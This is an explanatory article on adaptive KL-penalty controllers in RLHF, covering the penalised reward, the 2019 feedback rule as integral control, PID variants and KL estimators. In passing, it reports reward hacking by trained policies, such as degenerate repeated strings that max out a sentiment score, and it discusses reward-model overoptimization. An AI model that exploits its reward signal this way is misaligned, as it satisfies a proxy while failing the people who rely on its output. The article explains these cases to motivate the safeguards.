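# Adaptive KL-penalty controllers in RLHF: holding a policy at a fixed divergence from its reference model

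## What is the KL penalty in RLHF, and why would anyone hold it to a target?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. People compare responses, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with that second model. Because the predictions are imperfect, most RLHF systems also penalize the language model for drifting away from its starting version. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions, multiplied by a coefficient, β. Some systems keep β constant for the whole run (a fixed penalty). Others use an adaptive KL controller, which raises β when the measured divergence is above a chosen target and lowers it when the divergence is below.

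Most RLHF implementations include a KL penalty as of 2026, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which calls it the most popular form of regularisation (any device that restrains training). Adding a target for the divergence is less common.

### Policy, reference policy, reward model

In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns probabilities to actions. In RLHF, the policy π is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to each possible response y to a prompt x. The model produces a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the token probabilities.

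The reference policy, ρ, is a frozen model used to measure drift. According to Lambert, it is most often the instruction-tuned model, which has already learned from example answers, but it can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Training usually starts with π equal to ρ, so the divergence starts at zero.

The reward model, r, gives each response a score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the adaptive controller to RLHF, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text. They trained the reward model to give the chosen continuation the highest score, then rescaled the scores to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the reference policy's own responses. One unit of reward was therefore one standard deviation of the scores of those responses. In *Learning to summarize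 from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used pairs of summaries instead, and trained the model so that the difference between two scores gave the log odds of a labeller preferring one to the other. The score is the proxy reward. It stands for the true reward, which is the quality people would find if they read every response with care.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the training algorithm in both papers. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a loop in which the algorithm samples a batch from the current policy, scores it, makes several passes of updates over it, then samples again. Within each round, PPO tracks the ratio between an action's new probability and its probability when the batch was sampled. Once that ratio moves more than a set margin (20 per cent in the paper's example) in the direction the score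 favours, the algorithm stops rewarding further movement.

That margin limits each update but does little to limit how far the policy moves over many updates. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues ran PPO on 2 million responses in batches of 1,024, or nearly 2,000 rounds, and that many small steps in one direction can take a policy far from where it started. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes two restraints. One limits the distance from a recent version of the policy, for stability, and the other limits the distance from the reference policy. The KL penalty in RLHF is the second kind.

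### KL divergence by way of two responses

For a single prompt, the KL divergence of the policy from the reference is

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y|x) · log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where the sum runs over every possible response. It is the average, over responses that the policy itself would produce, of the log of policy probability divided by reference probability. In practice one also averages over prompts.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. After some training, the policy gives A 0.9 and B 0.1. The log-ratio for A is ln(0.9/0.5), about 0.59, and for B it is ln(0.1/0.5), about −1.61. The KL divergence is the average of these log-ratios weighted by the policy's probabilities, which is 0.9 × 0.59 − 0.1 × 1.61, or about 0.37.

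KL divergence is measured here in nats, units based on the natural logarithm. A log-ratio of one nat is a factor of e, about 2.7, in probability. The log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. In one experiment, Ziegler and colleagues held the policy at 10 nats on continuations of 24 tokens. Ten nats is a factor of about 22,000 for the whole continuation or, spread evenly, about 0.42 nats per token, a factor of about 1.5.

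A single log-ratio can be negative, as B's is, but the true average never is, as *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) points out. The paper also stresses that nobody can compute the sum exactly for two neural language models, because the number of possible responses is infinite, so every KL figure in an RLHF run is an estimate from samples. Swapping the two policies in the example changes the answer from 0.37 to 0.51, so KL is not a distance in the mathematical sense, although practitioners often call it one. RLHF uses the direction that weights each response by how often the policy produces it. Responses that the policy produces often, but to which the reference gave little probability, therefore add heavily to the KL. If the reference gave a response no probability, producing it would make the KL infinite, and, as *From Approximation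 to Emergence* (2026) notes, the policy can never acquire it.

### The penalised reward

Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on a modified reward:

R(x,y) = r(x,y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)].

Averaged over the policy's responses, the second term is β times the KL divergence. In the example above with β = 0.5, each A lowers the policy's reward by about 0.29 and each B raises it by about 0.80, for an average penalty of 0.18. During training, the reward model's score comes once, at the end of the response, while implementations usually spread the penalty over the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

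The 2019 paper gives several purposes for the penalty, and a little algebra helps to tell them apart. The average penalty splits into two parts:

−β KL(π‖ρ) = β H(π) + β E[log ρ(y|x)],

where H(π) is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, and E is the average over the policy's responses. The first part is an entropy bonus, a standard device in reinforcement learning for keeping a policy varied. Without it, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue, pure reward maximisation ends in collapse: the best policy puts all its probability on the single highest-scoring text. They add that this would happen even with a flawless reward model, so the entropy bonus is worth having for reasons that have nothing to do with reward errors.

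The second part, E[log ρ], rewards the policy for text that is probable under the reference model. This was part of the task definition in Ziegler and colleagues' style tasks, because labellers judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and happy, and the penalty had to keep it coherent and on topic. In the paper's samples from runs without the penalty, with a sentiment classifier as the reward, the policy reached a score equivalent to 99.97 per cent positive by answering unrelated story openings with the same string, "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Replacing the KL penalty with a plain entropy bonus led to different gibberish with about the same score. An entropy bonus encourages variety, but without E[log ρ] it doesn't encourage text that looks like English.

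The penalty's remaining purpose, and the most important one here, is to keep the policy from "moving too far from the range where r is valid", in the paper's words. The reward model, r, learns from particular responses, which in the simplest set-up are all sampled from the reference policy. Its scores can be trusted, if at all, only for similar responses. Stiennon and colleagues give the same reason, alongside the penalty's role as an entropy bonus.

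The penalty does not improve the reward itself, as a bug in one of Ziegler and colleagues' training runs showed. The bug flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty, so training favoured the lowest-rated text while still keeping it close to natural language. Labellers had been told to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, and the policy soon wrote only fluent, sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

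### What the best policy looks like for a given β

For any fixed β the penalised objective has an exact solution. Fold the reward into the reference by multiplying each ρ(y|x) by exp(r(x,y)/β), and let Z(x) be the total that makes the results sum to one. The result is

π*(y|x) = ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The average penalised reward for a prompt then equals β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when π and π* are identical, so π* is the unique optimum.

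Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, a 2026 lecture, calls this the reward-tilted reference. Every response keeps its reference probability as a starting weight, and the reward then tilts the weights towards high scores. Korbak and colleagues read the same formula as Bayesian updating, with the reference as the prior and the reward as the evidence. On either reading β determines how much reward it takes to justify a given departure. Return to the two responses, equally likely under the reference, and let A score one unit more than B:

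| β | Optimal probability of A | KL from reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.03 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 0.69 |

The last figure is close to ln 2, the most that a policy can diverge from an even choice between two responses. Real policies can diverge much further. Under the formula, a response that starts out a million times less likely than another becomes equally likely once its reward exceeds the other's by 13.8 × β. With β = 0.1, one of the fixed values in the 2019 paper, that is 1.4 standard deviations of the reference policy's scores.

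The reward r and β enter the formula only as the ratio r/β, so doubling A's lead to two units at β = 1 would give the same optimum as the table's row for β = 0.5. β therefore doesn't determine the divergence by itself. The divergence also depends on the scale of the rewards and on how many high-scoring responses are within the policy's reach, which nobody knows before the run.

### Reward-model overoptimization

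Reward-model overoptimization is training past the point where the true reward starts to fall, even though the proxy reward is still rising. Lambert writes that quality usually improves with the score at first, then peaks and declines as the score keeps rising. He connects this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people make it a target.

He also distinguishes overoptimization from overfitting, which it resembles. An overfitted model does well on its training examples and poorly on new examples of the same task. An overoptimized policy gets higher scores from the reward model on new prompts as well as old ones, but those scores no longer track the quality of its answers, for example because the reward model overrates long, confident answers or some rare token.

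Drift from the reference model matters because the reward model's errors are likely to be more frequent, and easier to exploit, on responses unlike those it was trained on. Researchers therefore often plot quality against KL divergence instead of training time. This makes it easy to think of KL as a budget, a maximum number of nats that the policy may move from the reference. Adaptive controllers may have been developed to enforce such a budget.

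### Where the target came from

Ziegler and colleagues gave a different reason. They wrote that models trained with the same β but different random seeds sometimes finished at "quite different values" of KL divergence, "making them hard to compare". (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, such as which responses the policy samples.) For some experiments, they therefore used a simple feedback rule that varied β to bring each run to a chosen KL.

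Runs with the same reward model, reference and β have the same exact solution π*, so they would reach the same divergence if training ran to perfection. The spread between seeds probably arises partly because runs stop short of π* and can stop in different places, though the paper does not make this link. In a test with a known reward function, Ziegler and colleagues found their policies well short of the optimum after 2 million samples, and most of the gap closed only after longer training. Noise in the penalty may also contribute, since Amini and colleagues report that a less noisy KL estimator made separate RLHF runs more alike.

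The spread matters for experiments because a policy can get more reward by moving further from the reference model. On their sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues found that allowing a larger KL raised reward but made the text less natural. Suppose one policy, trained on 5,000 human comparisons, finishes at 6 nats, and another, trained on 20,000, finishes at 14. If the second scores higher, the cause may be the extra labels or the extra 8 nats. Holding both at 10 nats removes the difference in KL, so the comparison tests the effect of the labels. The paper compared data sizes this way, using the controller to hold sentiment policies at 10 nats, and found little difference between 5,000 and 20,000 labels.

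Schulman and colleagues had already argued separately for adjusting β during training, observing that a single value rarely suits different problems, or even one problem from start to finish. Their version measured divergence from the previous policy at each update, so it controlled the size of each step but not the total drift.

Neither argument for a target is about safety. Ziegler and colleagues believed that the penalty kept the policy where the reward model was valid, but that justifies any KL penalty, including one with a fixed β. They did not test whether holding KL at a target leaves a policy less overoptimized than a constant coefficient that happens to reach the same divergence. They also did not treat the controller as necessary for every run, using it for the two style tasks but training their summarisation models with fixed coefficients of 0.1 for news articles and 0.03 for Reddit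 posts. Lambert describes a later return to small constant values of β, and says many recipes that check answers with a program instead of a reward model have no KL term at all.

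## How does the controller change the coefficient from step to step?

The feedback rule that Ziegler and colleagues used to bring runs to a chosen KL fits on two lines. After batch t, it compares the measured divergence with the target, limits the result, and multiplies β by a number close to 1:

e_t = clip[(KL_t − KL_target) / KL_target, −0.2, 0.2]

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + K_β · e_t)

KL_t is the divergence of the current policy from the reference policy, estimated from samples. The clip function replaces any value outside the range −0.2 to 0.2 with the nearer limit. The gain K_β, which was 0.1 in the paper, sets how strongly β responds to an error.

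If the target is 6 nats, a measurement of 6.3 is 5 per cent too high, so β rises by 0.5 per cent. A measurement of 5.4 is 10 per cent too low, so β falls by 1 per cent. The controller clips the error at 20 per cent in either direction, so measurements of 7.2, 12 and 60 nats all raise β by 2 per cent, and any measurement below 4.8 nats lowers it by 2 per cent. Clipping stops a single outlying measurement from changing β too much, but it also slows the controller's response when the divergence really is far from the target.

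β changes once per batch. In the 2019 style tasks, PPO made four passes over each batch of 1,024 responses with β held constant, and the new value applied to the next batch, so the controller had nearly 2,000 chances to act in a run.

### Gain and horizon in code

Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of OpenAI's original code, gives the update in a slightly different form:

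β ← β · (1 + e · n_steps / horizon)

The error e is the same clipped quantity as before, but n_steps divided by the horizon replaces K_β. The sentiment and descriptiveness tasks used a starting β of 0.15, a target of 6 and a horizon of 10,000. If n_steps counts the responses in a batch, the ratio is 1,024/10,000, or 0.1024, which rounds to the paper's K_β of 0.1.

The ratio ties how fast β can change to the number of responses processed. Halving the batch to 512 halves the gain, but the same amount of data then produces twice as many updates, so β can change by about as much. RL4LMs, a library for training text generators with reinforcement learning, instead fixes the gain at 0.1 in its code, so halving the batch lets β change twice as fast per response.

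PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documentation describes the horizon as a scaling factor for how aggressively the coefficient changes, with a longer horizon meaning slower change. The effect of a given horizon depends on the unit in which steps are counted, and library documentation can leave that unit unclear. OpenDILab's *Source code for lightrft.trainer.kl_controller* contains the same formula but describes n_steps as the number of training steps taken. A programmer who read that as one step per update, and kept the horizon at 10,000, would get a gain of 0.0001. Doubling β would then take about 35,000 updates, so the penalty would be fixed in practice. A programmer who counted tokens, at 24 per response, would get a gain of about 2.5, and β could change by 49 per cent in a single update.

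Hugging Face's explanation of the rule also contains two mistakes. It describes the KL as the divergence between the current policy and the previous one, but the 2019 formula compares the current policy with the reference policy, as PyTorch's page confirms. It also describes β as changing when the KL leaves a target range, but the formula has no range in which β stays fixed. The ±0.2 limits the size of the error, so a KL of 6.01 against a target of 6 still raises β by 0.017 per cent. Both descriptions would be correct for an older rule from 2017, described below.

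RL4LMs includes a test that shows how little β moves in a few updates. It sets both β and the target KL to 0.1, then feeds in KL values of −0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. (Sampling noise can make an estimated KL negative.) The raw errors are −300, +200 and +300 per cent. With these errors clipped, β goes from 0.1 to 0.098, then to just under 0.1, and then to 0.102.

### A trace from the start of training

At 2 per cent per update, β takes about 35 updates to double and about 116 to grow tenfold. Whether that is slow depends on how fast KL changes, and the difference between the two rates is likely to matter most at the start of a run.

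Because KL starts at zero, the first raw error is −1 and the clipped error is −0.2. Every run that starts this way therefore opens with β falling by 2 per cent per update, and the fall continues at that rate until KL reaches 80 per cent of the target. Suppose that this takes 100 updates, after which KL climbs through the target and past it:

| Updates | Measured KL (target 6) | Clipped error | Change in β per update | β at the end |
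|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | below 4.8 | −0.2 | −2% | 0.020 |
| 101–120 | 5.4 | −0.1 | −1% | 0.016 |
| 121–140 | 6.6 | +0.1 | +1% | 0.020 |
| 141–242 | above 7.2 | +0.2 | +2% | 0.150 |

β falls from 0.15 to 0.02 over the first 100 updates. Returning to 0.15 takes 102 updates at the maximum rate, and would take about 200 if KL stayed at 6.6 nats, where β grows by only 1 per cent per update. The full fall and recovery uses about 248,000 responses, an eighth of a 2-million-response run.

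The early fall in β does little harm at first, because the penalty on a response is β times its log-ratio and early log-ratios are tiny. In Hugging Face's worked example, a three-token response has log-ratios of zero before the first gradient step and −0.33, −0.04 and 0.64 after it. The total is 0.26, so even at the starting β of 0.15 the penalty is only 0.04 units of reward. The harm comes later, because β stays low.

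β is lowest when KL crosses the target, because the error changes sign there. At a β of 0.016, a response with a log-ratio of 6 nats loses 0.10 units of reward, compared with 0.90 at the original β of 0.15. The policy therefore reaches the target under a very weak penalty, which starts to grow only once KL is too high, so the rule risks overshooting the target.

The size of the overshoot depends on what value of β would have held KL at 6, which nobody knows in advance. If that value is 0.016, the early fall moved β toward it and there is no overshoot to correct. If it is 0.05, β passed it after about 55 updates, and the rest of the fall added to the overshoot.

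When Hugging Face trained a larger model, GPT-2 XL, on the sentiment task, KL spiked, reaching 17.5 nats in one random seed against a listed target of 6. Hugging Face traces the spikes to PyTorch's version of Adam, the optimiser that turns gradients into parameter changes, which made larger early changes than the version in OpenAI's code. The controller probably didn't cause the spike, but it could do little to correct it, because β rises by the same 2 per cent per update at 17.5 nats as at 7.2 and takes 55 updates to triple.

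The problem is worse when the policy cannot reach the target, or takes a very long time to reach it. After 500 updates with the divergence below 80 per cent of the target, a β of 0.15 falls to about 0.000006, and raising it back to 0.15 would take about 510 updates. Control engineers call this windup, because the controller keeps accumulating a correction long after the correction has stopped having any effect. Neither the 2019 rule nor OpenDILab's code sets a lower limit on β, but adding one is an easy remedy. With a floor of 0.05, for example, β could return to 0.15 in at most about 55 updates at full speed.

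### Why the rule is integral control

Taking logarithms of the update makes its structure easier to see. For small errors, ln(1 + 0.1e) is very nearly 0.1e, so

ln β_{t+1} ≈ ln β_t + 0.1 · e_t

and, after T updates,

ln β_T ≈ ln β_0 + 0.1 · (e_0 + e_1 + … + e_{T−1}).

The current value of β reflects every error since the run began. In control theory, integral control makes a correction proportional to the sum of past errors, while proportional control makes one proportional to the present error alone.

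Ziegler and colleagues called their rule a "log-space proportional controller". The name makes sense if it refers to the change in ln β at each step, which is proportional to the error. But the penalty depends on β itself, and ln β is a running total of these changes. A proportional controller in the usual sense would set ln β to ln β_0 + 0.1 · e_t. With the paper's gain and clip, β would then stay within about 2 per cent of its starting value, which would make the controller nearly useless.

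The classification matters because engineers know a good deal about how integral control behaves. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, applied that knowledge to a closely related problem. They trained simulated robots to reach goals while keeping the cost of hitting hazards below a limit. The standard method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and adjusts λ after each batch:

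λ ← max(0, λ + K_I · (cost − limit))

The update for λ is almost the same as the 2019 RLHF controller, with λ in place of β, cost in place of KL, and the limit in place of the target. The main difference is that it adds to λ itself, whereas the RLHF controller in effect adds to ln β. Stooke and colleagues identify the λ update as integral control.

Working with the logarithm keeps the controller's speed the same at any reward scale. If every reward is ten times larger, the coefficient must be too. Under the additive rule, λ then takes longer to get there, and Stooke and colleagues found that learning proceeded as if all the controller's settings had been divided by ten. They needed an extra rescaling step to correct for this. With a rule that changes β by a percentage, only the starting value needs adjusting. The disadvantage is that percentage changes are small in absolute terms when β is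 small, which is why the climb back from 0.02 is so slow.

### Steady error, lag and oscillation

Integral control leaves no steady error. While KL stays above the target, the sum of past errors keeps growing and β keeps rising, so KL can settle only at the target. A purely proportional controller can leave a steady error. If holding KL at 6 nats takes a β well above the baseline, the proportional rule can supply that β only while KL is above 6, so KL settles above the target. Stooke and colleagues keep the integral term in all their designs for this reason.

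The clip slightly weakens the guarantee that KL averages to the target, because over a long, settled run the clipped error averages to zero, not the raw error. Suppose the target is 6 nats and one batch in ten spikes to 18. Each spike counts as only +0.2, so the other nine batches need an average error of −0.022, or a KL of about 5.87 nats, to cancel it. Mean KL is then about 7.1 nats, 18 per cent over target, but β has no tendency to rise further. If KL varied by only a few per cent, without spikes, the discrepancy would be negligible.

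The guarantee also assumes that the right β stays constant, and during training it may not. Stooke and colleagues note that, for their robots, the pressure reward learning puts on the constraint can change as learning goes on. Because β rises only while KL is above its target, KL stays about 2 per cent too high, near 6.1, if the β needed to hold it at 6 doubles every 350 updates. If the required β doubles every 70 updates, KL stays near 6.6. If it doubles faster than every 35 updates, the controller's β falls further and further behind, because it can rise by at most 2 per cent per update.

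The third weakness is oscillation, which occurs because β keeps rising for as long as KL is above the target. β therefore peaks when KL has already come back down to the target, and the excess penalty pushes KL below it. β then falls until KL has climbed back to the target, by which time the penalty is too weak. In a smooth cycle, β trails KL by a quarter of a period, or 90 degrees. Stooke and colleagues observed this 90-degree shift between cost and λ in a simulated four-legged robot, with both oscillating throughout training.

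A simple model shows when to expect this. Assume that for every value of β there is a level where KL would eventually settle, that a 1 per cent rise in β lowers this level by 1 per cent, and that with each update KL covers a fraction a of the remaining distance. Near the target, where the clip plays no part, the relative error e then follows

e″ + a·e′ + a·K·e = 0,

where K is the controller's gain and the primes stand for rates of change per update. This is the equation of a weight on a spring with friction. It oscillates whenever a is smaller than 4K, which with K = 0.1 means whenever the policy covers less than 40 per cent of the distance in one update.

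Language-model training probably moves much more slowly than that. With a = 0.02, each full swing takes about 144 updates and is about a quarter the size of the one before, so the oscillation takes several hundred updates to die away. Preventing it altogether would require a K of no more than 0.005. β could then change by at most 0.1 per cent per update and would take about 700 updates to double. Lowering K therefore reduces oscillation but makes β slower to adjust. Real training is noisier and less regular than this model, so these figures show only the rough scale of the problem.

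### The 2017 rule in PPO

The adaptive coefficient in the first PPO paper was much more abrupt. After each policy update, Schulman and colleagues computed d, the average KL between the policy before the update and the policy after it, and compared it with a target:

- if d is below the target divided by 1.5, halve β;
- if d is above the target multiplied by 1.5, double β;
- otherwise, leave β unchanged.

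Going from 0.15 to about 0.02 takes this rule three updates, against 100 for the 2019 rule. Such speed is reasonable because the two rules control different things. In the 2017 version the comparison policy is replaced after every update, so d starts again from zero each time, and a change in β shows its full effect in the next measurement. Divergence from a frozen reference builds up over hundreds of updates and may take just as long to come down. Doubling β every time KL was too high would then mean many doublings before the first had taken effect. (The average in d also runs over the old policy's actions, the opposite direction from the KL in RLHF.)

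The band from two-thirds of the target to 1.5 times the target is wide enough for the crude steps in β. If doubling β halves d, a value just above the band lands inside it. Schulman and colleagues chose both the 1.5 and the 2 by rule of thumb and reported that results were not very sensitive to them. The starting β also mattered little, because it adjusted within a few updates. Updates rarely produced a KL far from the target.

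They nevertheless preferred another method. On seven simulated robotics tasks, with three random seeds each, they compared the adaptive penalty with fixed penalties and with clipping, the margin on probability ratios that PPO normally uses. Scores ran from 0 for a random policy to 1 for the best result on each task:

| Method | Settings tried | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping | margins of 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.70–0.82 |
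| Adaptive KL penalty | targets of 0.003 to 0.03 | 0.68–0.74 |
| Fixed KL penalty | β of 0.3 to 10 | 0.62–0.72 |

The paper kept the adaptive version as a baseline. Its best setting beat the best fixed coefficient by only 0.02, a small gap for 21 runs per setting. This result is not evidence for or against a KL target in RLHF, which limits total drift rather than the size of each step.

### Adding proportional and derivative terms

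The usual engineering cure for an oscillating integral controller is to add two more terms, giving proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control. Stooke and colleagues compute λ afresh after each batch from three quantities:

- the present excess of cost over the limit, times K_P;
- the running total of that excess, never allowed below zero, times K_I;
- the rise in cost since the previous batch, or zero if cost has fallen, times K_D.

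If the sum is negative, they set λ to zero. With K_P and K_D at zero, the method reduces to the ordinary integral rule.

The proportional term responds to an error immediately and disappears when the error does. In the spring model above, it adds friction. Adding P·e_t to ln β changes the middle term from a·e′ to a(1 + P)·e′ and leaves the rest unchanged. With a = 0.02 and K = 0.1, a P of about 3.5 removes the oscillation without slowing the integral part. A KL 10 per cent over target would then immediately raise β by about 42 per cent, and β would drop back as KL did. The drawback is sensitivity to noise, since a 5 per cent measurement error would move β by 19 per cent. Stooke and colleagues smoothed the proportional and derivative inputs to cope with noisy cost estimates.

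The derivative term depends on whether cost is rising, whatever its level, so it can strengthen the penalty before cost reaches the limit. This would be useful in RLHF, where the 2019 rule weakens the penalty throughout KL's first climb from zero. A derivative term would push toward a stronger penalty, and push harder the faster KL rose. Stooke and colleagues found that derivative control removed overshoot in their example and could slow the approach to the limit, but they warn that it may be prone to instability.

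The experiments used Safety Gym, a set of environments in which simulated robots must move around hazards. In most of them, the integral-only method either oscillated or overshot and settled slowly. Adding a proportional term damped the oscillations and kept rewards high over a wide range of integral gains.

In one comparison, Stooke and colleagues also stopped the cost from oscillating by simply raising the integral gain K_I from 0.001 to 0.1. But λ then swung between extremes from batch to batch, and the robot learned less and earned less reward. For RLHF, this is a reason not to judge a controller by its KL curve alone. A controller can keep KL flat by changing β sharply from batch to batch, which means the policy is optimising a different trade-off on each one.

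It is uncertain how far the improvement carries over to other settings. *Saute RL* (2022), a later paper on safe reinforcement learning, compared PID control with an ordinary multiplier method and found no significant difference in performance, even after considerable tuning. On one driving task, both methods had the same average reward. The PID version had a lower mean cost (13.7 against 16.7) but a higher 99th-percentile cost (83 against 64). Neither study involved language models or a KL penalty, so they are useful for RLHF mainly as an account of the dynamics.

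### PID control of β

More recent work does apply PID rules to a KL coefficient. Zhou (2026), in *Pixelis*, used one to train an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that works on images and videos with tools such as zooming, segmentation and text recognition. The target was a KL of 0.15 per token, within a corridor from 0.10 to 0.20. After each optimiser step, β changed as follows:

β_{t+1} = β_t · [1 + 0.30·e_t + 0.05·I_t + 0.10·(e_t − e_{t−1})]

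The rule keeps I_t, the running total of the errors, between −5 and 5 to guard against windup, and keeps β between 0.001 and 100. It smooths the measured KL before computing the error, and omits the last term for the first 100 steps, when sudden changes could destabilize the controller. Zhou also describes dividing the error by the target, which makes it a relative error like the one in the 2019 rule.

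Zhou's rule responds much more strongly than the 2019 rule. When the KL is 20 per cent over target, the 0.30 term alone raises β by 6 per cent, compared with 2 per cent under the 2019 rule. Because Zhou's rule doesn't clip individual errors, the same term raises β by 30 per cent when the KL is twice the target.

Each of the three terms, however, behaves as if it had been summed once more than its name suggests. This is because Stooke and colleagues' formula sets the coefficient, while Zhou's sets the percentage change in it, and the changes add up in ln β. The "proportional" term becomes integral control, and with the other two gains at zero the formula is the 2019 rule with a larger gain and no clip. The "derivative" term becomes proportional control, since a sum of successive differences gives back the current error. The "integral" term becomes a sum of sums. The design therefore has some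 of the damping that the 2019 rule lacks, though with a gain of only 0.10, and it has no true derivative term to anticipate a rise in KL.

*Forecast Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Electricity Load Scheduling* (2026) has the same feature in additive form. Its controller adds all three PID terms to the previous coefficient of PPO's KL penalty and floors the result at zero. The paper reports smoother convergence in scheduling electricity use on dairy farms.

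A sum of sums makes windup worse, and Zhou's limit on I_t is fairly loose. Suppose KL starts near zero and errors are relative to the target. I_t reaches −5 after about five updates, and β then falls by 55 per cent per update. Starting from 1, β would reach the floor of 0.001 in about ten updates. If KL then rose to 20 per cent over target and stayed there, β would remain at the floor for about another 20 updates, until enough positive errors had cancelled the stored negative ones. Without the floor, the recovery would take even longer.

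Zhou reports better results than this arithmetic suggests. He says the PID rule settles faster and overshoots less than purely proportional updates when the data shift, and that he chose the gains to keep rise time under 200 steps and overshoot below 10 per cent in his own audits. In a test where the model kept learning from unlabelled examples for 8,000 updates, median KL was about 0.16 and the 95th percentile about 0.19, both inside the corridor, while accuracy rose from 73.0 to 76.5 per cent. Without KL control, KL rose above 0.40 and accuracy collapsed.

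That last comparison is between control and no control, so it supports restraining the policy in some way but provides little evidence about whether PID is better than the simpler rule. The test was also easier in one respect than holding a policy near a frozen reference, because the penalty during this phase measured divergence from a slowly moving average of the policy itself. Since the average follows the policy, KL tends to fall on its own whenever the policy stops moving, and the model can end up far from where it began even if KL stays at 0.16 per token.

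## Which KL number is held, and how is the target chosen?

Zhou's controller had a target KL of 0.15 nats per token, while the 2019 controllers had targets of 6 to 10 nats per response. All of these controllers use an estimate of the KL, which can be computed with any of several formulas. Interpreting a target therefore requires knowing both its unit and the estimator.

### Three estimators and a negative KL

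Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, a note by the lead author of the PPO paper, compares three formulas for estimating KL from sampled responses. Each gives one value per sampled response, and the KL estimate is the average of those values. With w standing for ρ(y|x)/π(y|x), the reference probability divided by the policy probability, they are:

- k1 = −log w
- k2 = ½(log w)²
- k3 = (w − 1) − log w

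k1 is the plain log-ratio. Its average over the policy's responses is the KL by definition, so it has no bias. But when the two models are close it is negative for about half the samples, and large positive and negative values have to cancel before a small KL shows up. k2 is never negative and is much less noisy at small KL, at the price of some bias. k3 removes the bias with a trick. The average of w over the policy's own samples is exactly 1, because weighting ρ/π by π leaves ρ, which sums to one. Adding w − 1 therefore changes the individual values but not their average. And since log w never exceeds w − 1, k3 cannot be negative.

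Take the two responses from the first section again. The policy gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the reference gives each 0.5, and the true KL is 0.37. Suppose a batch of five responses happens to contain three As and two Bs:

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Long-run average | Estimate from AAABB | Standard deviation per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 | −0.29 | 0.66 |
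| k2 | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| k3 | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 | 1.04 | 0.67 |

The plain estimate, k1, is −0.29, although the true KL cannot be negative. About 8 per cent of five-draw batches contain two or more Bs, and every such batch gives a negative k1. The k3 estimate from this batch is positive but just as far from the true KL, and k3 is slightly noisier than k1 in this example.

k3 does much better in Schulman's own tests, which used two normal distributions. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the KL, against 1.4 times for k2 and k3. With a true KL of 0.5, it was 2 times the KL for k1 and about 1.7 times for the others, and k2 was 25 per cent too high on average. He concluded that k3 appeared strictly better than k2. However, k3's advantage over k1 shrinks as KL grows, and working out the variances for his example shows that it reverses beyond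 about 0.63 nats. At 6 nats, k1 would have a standard deviation of about 3.5 nats per response and k3 one of about 400, because w is enormous for the occasional response to which the reference assigns a much higher probability than the policy does. Amini and colleagues prove that k3 is not guaranteed to have lower variance than the plain log-ratio, and in their experiments its variance could be unbounded.

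So k3 is a poor choice for whole responses at the targets used in 2019. It makes more sense token by token, where the KL is usually small. At 0.25 nats per token, under the same normal model, the standard deviation is 0.39 for k3 and 0.71 for k1.

Amini and colleagues offer a better estimator, which adds up the exact KL at each position in a sampled response. This KL can be computed exactly because the two models have already produced probabilities for every possible next token. The estimator is unbiased, cannot be negative, and never has higher variance than k1. If A and B above were single tokens, it would give 0.37 for every batch. Amini and colleagues say the method needs no extra computation. Sun, Gupta and Iyyer (2023), in *Exploring the impact of low-rank adaptation on the performance, efficiency, and regularization*, say implementations usually keep only the sampled token's probability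 to save memory, since GPT-2 has 50,257 possible tokens at every position. Both claims can be right, since a program that has the two distributions in memory at once can compute the KL and then discard them.

How much this matters to a controller depends mostly on batch size. If log-ratios are roughly normal, a batch of 1,024 responses at 6 nats gives k1 a typical error of 0.11 nats, or 1.8 per cent. An error of that size changes β by less than 0.2 per cent under the 2019 rule, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel over later updates. The relative noise is far greater at the start of training, but it is harmless because the rule changes β by the same percentage for every value below 4.8 nats. With only 16 responses per batch, the typical error is 14 per cent, which would move β by more than 1 per cent per update.

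### Measuring KL and penalising it

A controller needs only the value of the KL, but the penalty also has to push the policy in the right direction. An estimator that measures the KL well can therefore be useless as a penalty.

Implementations put the penalty either in the reward, as the 2019 paper did, or directly in the loss, which the training algorithm differentiates. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that k1 gives an unbiased gradient in the reward, but that its gradient in the loss averages to zero. The policy's probabilities always sum to one, so the derivative of log π averages to zero over the policy's own samples, and the reference is fixed, so it contributes no gradient. If KL stayed above target, a controller attached to k1 in the loss would keep raising β, which would add noise to the gradient but have no average effect on KL.

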